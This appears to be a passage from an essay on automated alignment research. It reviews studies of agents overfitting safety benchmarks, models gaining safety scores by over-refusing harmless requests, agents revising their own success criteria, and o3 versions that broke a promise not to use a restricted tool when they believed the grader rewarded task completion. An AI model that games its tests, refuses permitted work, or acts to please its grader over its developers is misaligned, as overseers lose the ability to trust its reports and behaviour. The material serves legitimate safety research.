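Chen and colleagues tested what happens when agents optimise a single benchmark. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on the benchmark it was trained for. On two related benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9 percent and closed it by 2.0 percent, respectively. Three teams working on jailbreaks each improved the score on their own benchmark, but their winning methods changed the average score on the others by no more than 0.03. The agents had done what the score rewarded, so a monitor would have had no reason to stop them.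 The researchers fixed the problem by choosing a better score.

A model can also appear safer if it refuses more requests, including harmless ones. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring submission got 48 points and the best acceptable one got 22. The evaluator rejected the higher-scoring one because its model refused too many harmless requests, which was at least part of the reason for 69 of the run's 73 rejections. Chen and colleagues had expected this shortcut and added a check for it in advance. Without that check, the less helpful model would have won.

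Even a good set of benchmarks may stop being informative near the top of the ranking. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the ranking with Petri, which scores behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. In both cases, the method near the middle already showed almost all the improvement that Petri could detect. This could mean that later benchmark gains contributed less and less to the goal, but the researchers audited only four methods for each failure, and the data are also consistent with slow continued improvement.

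### Choosing the measure

One objection to the whole approach is that choosing the measure is the hard part, and these results support it. Wen and colleagues partly agree. They expect the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three case studies from Arcadia Impact in which metrics often failed to capture the intent of the alignment question. Researchers who read the agents' logs also often formed wrong impressions.

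*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) develops the objection. It calls a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if people make systematic errors when judging its results. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, since people are good at it even though they can't state the rule. Deciding how much can be inferred from a laboratory test about the behaviour of a powerful AI system is fuzzy and hard to supervise.

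Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research depends on several tasks of this second kind. People can't safely put a powerful system into a dangerous situation to see whether it misbehaves, so they must rely on proxies and judge what the results imply. They must also decide which research directions deserve resources and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. An exploration criterion is meant to guide these decisions, so a task with a clear score can still be part of a research programme that nobody knows how to score.

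Another such task is combining evidence. Suppose ten studies each have a 50 percent chance of missing a dangerous tendency in a model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, and all would miss the tendency if it were false, the chance is at least 1 in 10. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share such assumptions. Even if each study were done well and answered its own question, the overall safety assessment would be far too confident.

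Agents trained on human feedback may also make errors that are harder to find than human ones, because the training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Agents can produce more work than people have time to check, and some of their mistakes may be unlike those people make. The danger grows when agents design their own measures, because a hidden flaw in a measure then affects all the research that optimises for it.

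Researchers in other sciences also make errors of judgement and usually correct them over time. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't count on this, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Their argument is persuasive for a final decision about a very capable system, but it applies less to a study of sycophancy in a small model, where people can discover a mistake and easily repeat the work. They also don't measure how often such errors go undetected.

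The proposal to keep refining a scoring guide is a partial answer. It should work for flaws that people can recognise once they see the results, such as a model that refuses everything. Refinement may take many rounds, since the agents in the April experiment kept finding new exploits. It won't help if the agents produce convincing work on the wrong question and the reviewers share their misunderstanding.

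### Where a bad revision does most harm

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, November 2026) divides the work in a way that helps locate the risk. Empirical research means designing and running experiments for a given idea of what to aim at. Conceptual research means working out what to aim at and how to measure it. Direct work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking its training data or supervising it during training. Researchers usually design benchmarks as part of empirical work, but Cotton-Barratt groups benchmark design with conceptual research because neither has a verifiable signal of progress.

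The sycophancy project could involve all three:

| Kind of work | Example | How a harmful revision might come to light | What it could damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Find the training data that most reduces a sycophancy score | The score stalls, or a hidden test fails | Mostly the project's own time and budget |
| Conceptual | Decide what counts as sycophancy and how to score it | Experts disagree, or problems appear much later | Every project that uses the score |
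| Direct | Select training data for a model that people will use | Audits find bad behaviour, if they look for the right kind | The model and the people who rely on it |

Criterion revision is probably hardest to detect in conceptual research. Imagine that an agent designing a sycophancy score has to choose between measuring whether a model agrees with a user's false claim and measuring whether it relies on that claim in later reasoning. Reliance takes longer to measure, and after several failed attempts the agent comes to prefer quick measures, so it drops reliance from the score. Ten other agents then train models against this score, and all of them succeed. The models might politely disagree with users and still reason from the users' false beliefs, and hidden tests would not detect this if people had built them around the same definition of sycophancy.

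In direct work, a bad revision may be easier to notice, but it can do harm sooner. In an early example from the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one closed 65 percent of the safety gap with about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent.

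The result is impressive, but there was no independent test, because Petri produced both the score that Sonnet 5 optimised and the final figure. Chen and colleagues also caution that they measured only ten failures and that the finding doesn't directly apply to alignment as a whole. They did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They let Sonnet 5 create data but not change the training method, and the system rejected solutions that made any of the ten failures significantly worse.

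The risk would be greatest if one agent both trained its successor and revised the definition of success. An error in the definition could then pass into the new model, which might design the next measure of success. No published experiment has tested how often this would happen.

Keeping agents out of conceptual research altogether would also have drawbacks. Cotton-Barratt expects empirical research to become automated anyway, because it needs much the same abilities as research on AI capabilities. That would increase the need for good measures, and he thinks speeding up the automation of conceptual research is probably worthwhile despite the risks. A team could let agents propose measures while people decide which ones to adopt. It could also keep scoring new work with the old measure, and investigate if the old and new scores suddenly diverge.

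### Agents that learn to side with their grader

The case for measurable tasks has so far assumed that an agent's behaviour when it is scored is some evidence of its behaviour when it is not. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It studies reward-seeking, a model's tendency to act on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader can be the program that scores the model in training, a test, or a monitor that watches it in use.

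When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves like one that cares about the developers' intentions. To tell them apart, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewarded a behaviour and the developers preferred its opposite, and in the other, these preferences were reversed. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been less reliable, because a model may suspect a test and adjust its answers.

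In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers define the grader gap for a behaviour f as

gap = rate of f when the grader rewards f − rate of f when the grader rewards the opposite,

with the developers always on the other side. A model that follows its grader has a positive gap, and one that follows its developers has a negative gap.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 points.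 For an earlier version, the rates were 40 and 24 percent, a gap of 16 points.

The same trend appeared, on average, across 14 coding tests involving harmless style choices, though its strength varied by test. The models' sensitivity to other authorities changed much less. Training a different model to exploit its tests also raised its gap from 33 to 86 points, so a history of successful reward hacking may worsen this tendency.

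An AAR with this tendency could do excellent work on tasks with a good metric and then go wrong when it had to choose a question or design a measure. Its exploration criterion would depend partly on what it expected reviewers to approve. If the reviewers changed, or if it came to believe that nobody was checking, its priorities could shift even with the same instructions and written criterion. A good record on measurable tasks would be poor evidence that it could be trusted with conceptual research.

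The models that AARs train could have the same problem. A method that raises benchmark scores might teach a model what scores well on tests without changing how it behaves elsewhere. In the runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more aware of being tested, but they did not check for this in their main experiments. The small models in those experiments may be less able to recognise a test, which would make the problem less likely.

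Højmark and colleagues did not study research agents, and their o3 versions had not received the safety training that a released model would get. A developer could adapt their method to test whether the concern applies to its own research agent. It would train one copy of the agent on documents in which reviewers reward quick, positive results, and another on documents in which they reward slow work on the causes of a problem. In both cases, the people who assigned the question would want the opposite of what the reviewers reward. If the two copies then ranked the same list of proposed experiments differently, each matching its supposed reviewers' preferences, the developer would know that the agent's choice of questions depended on who it thought was grading it.
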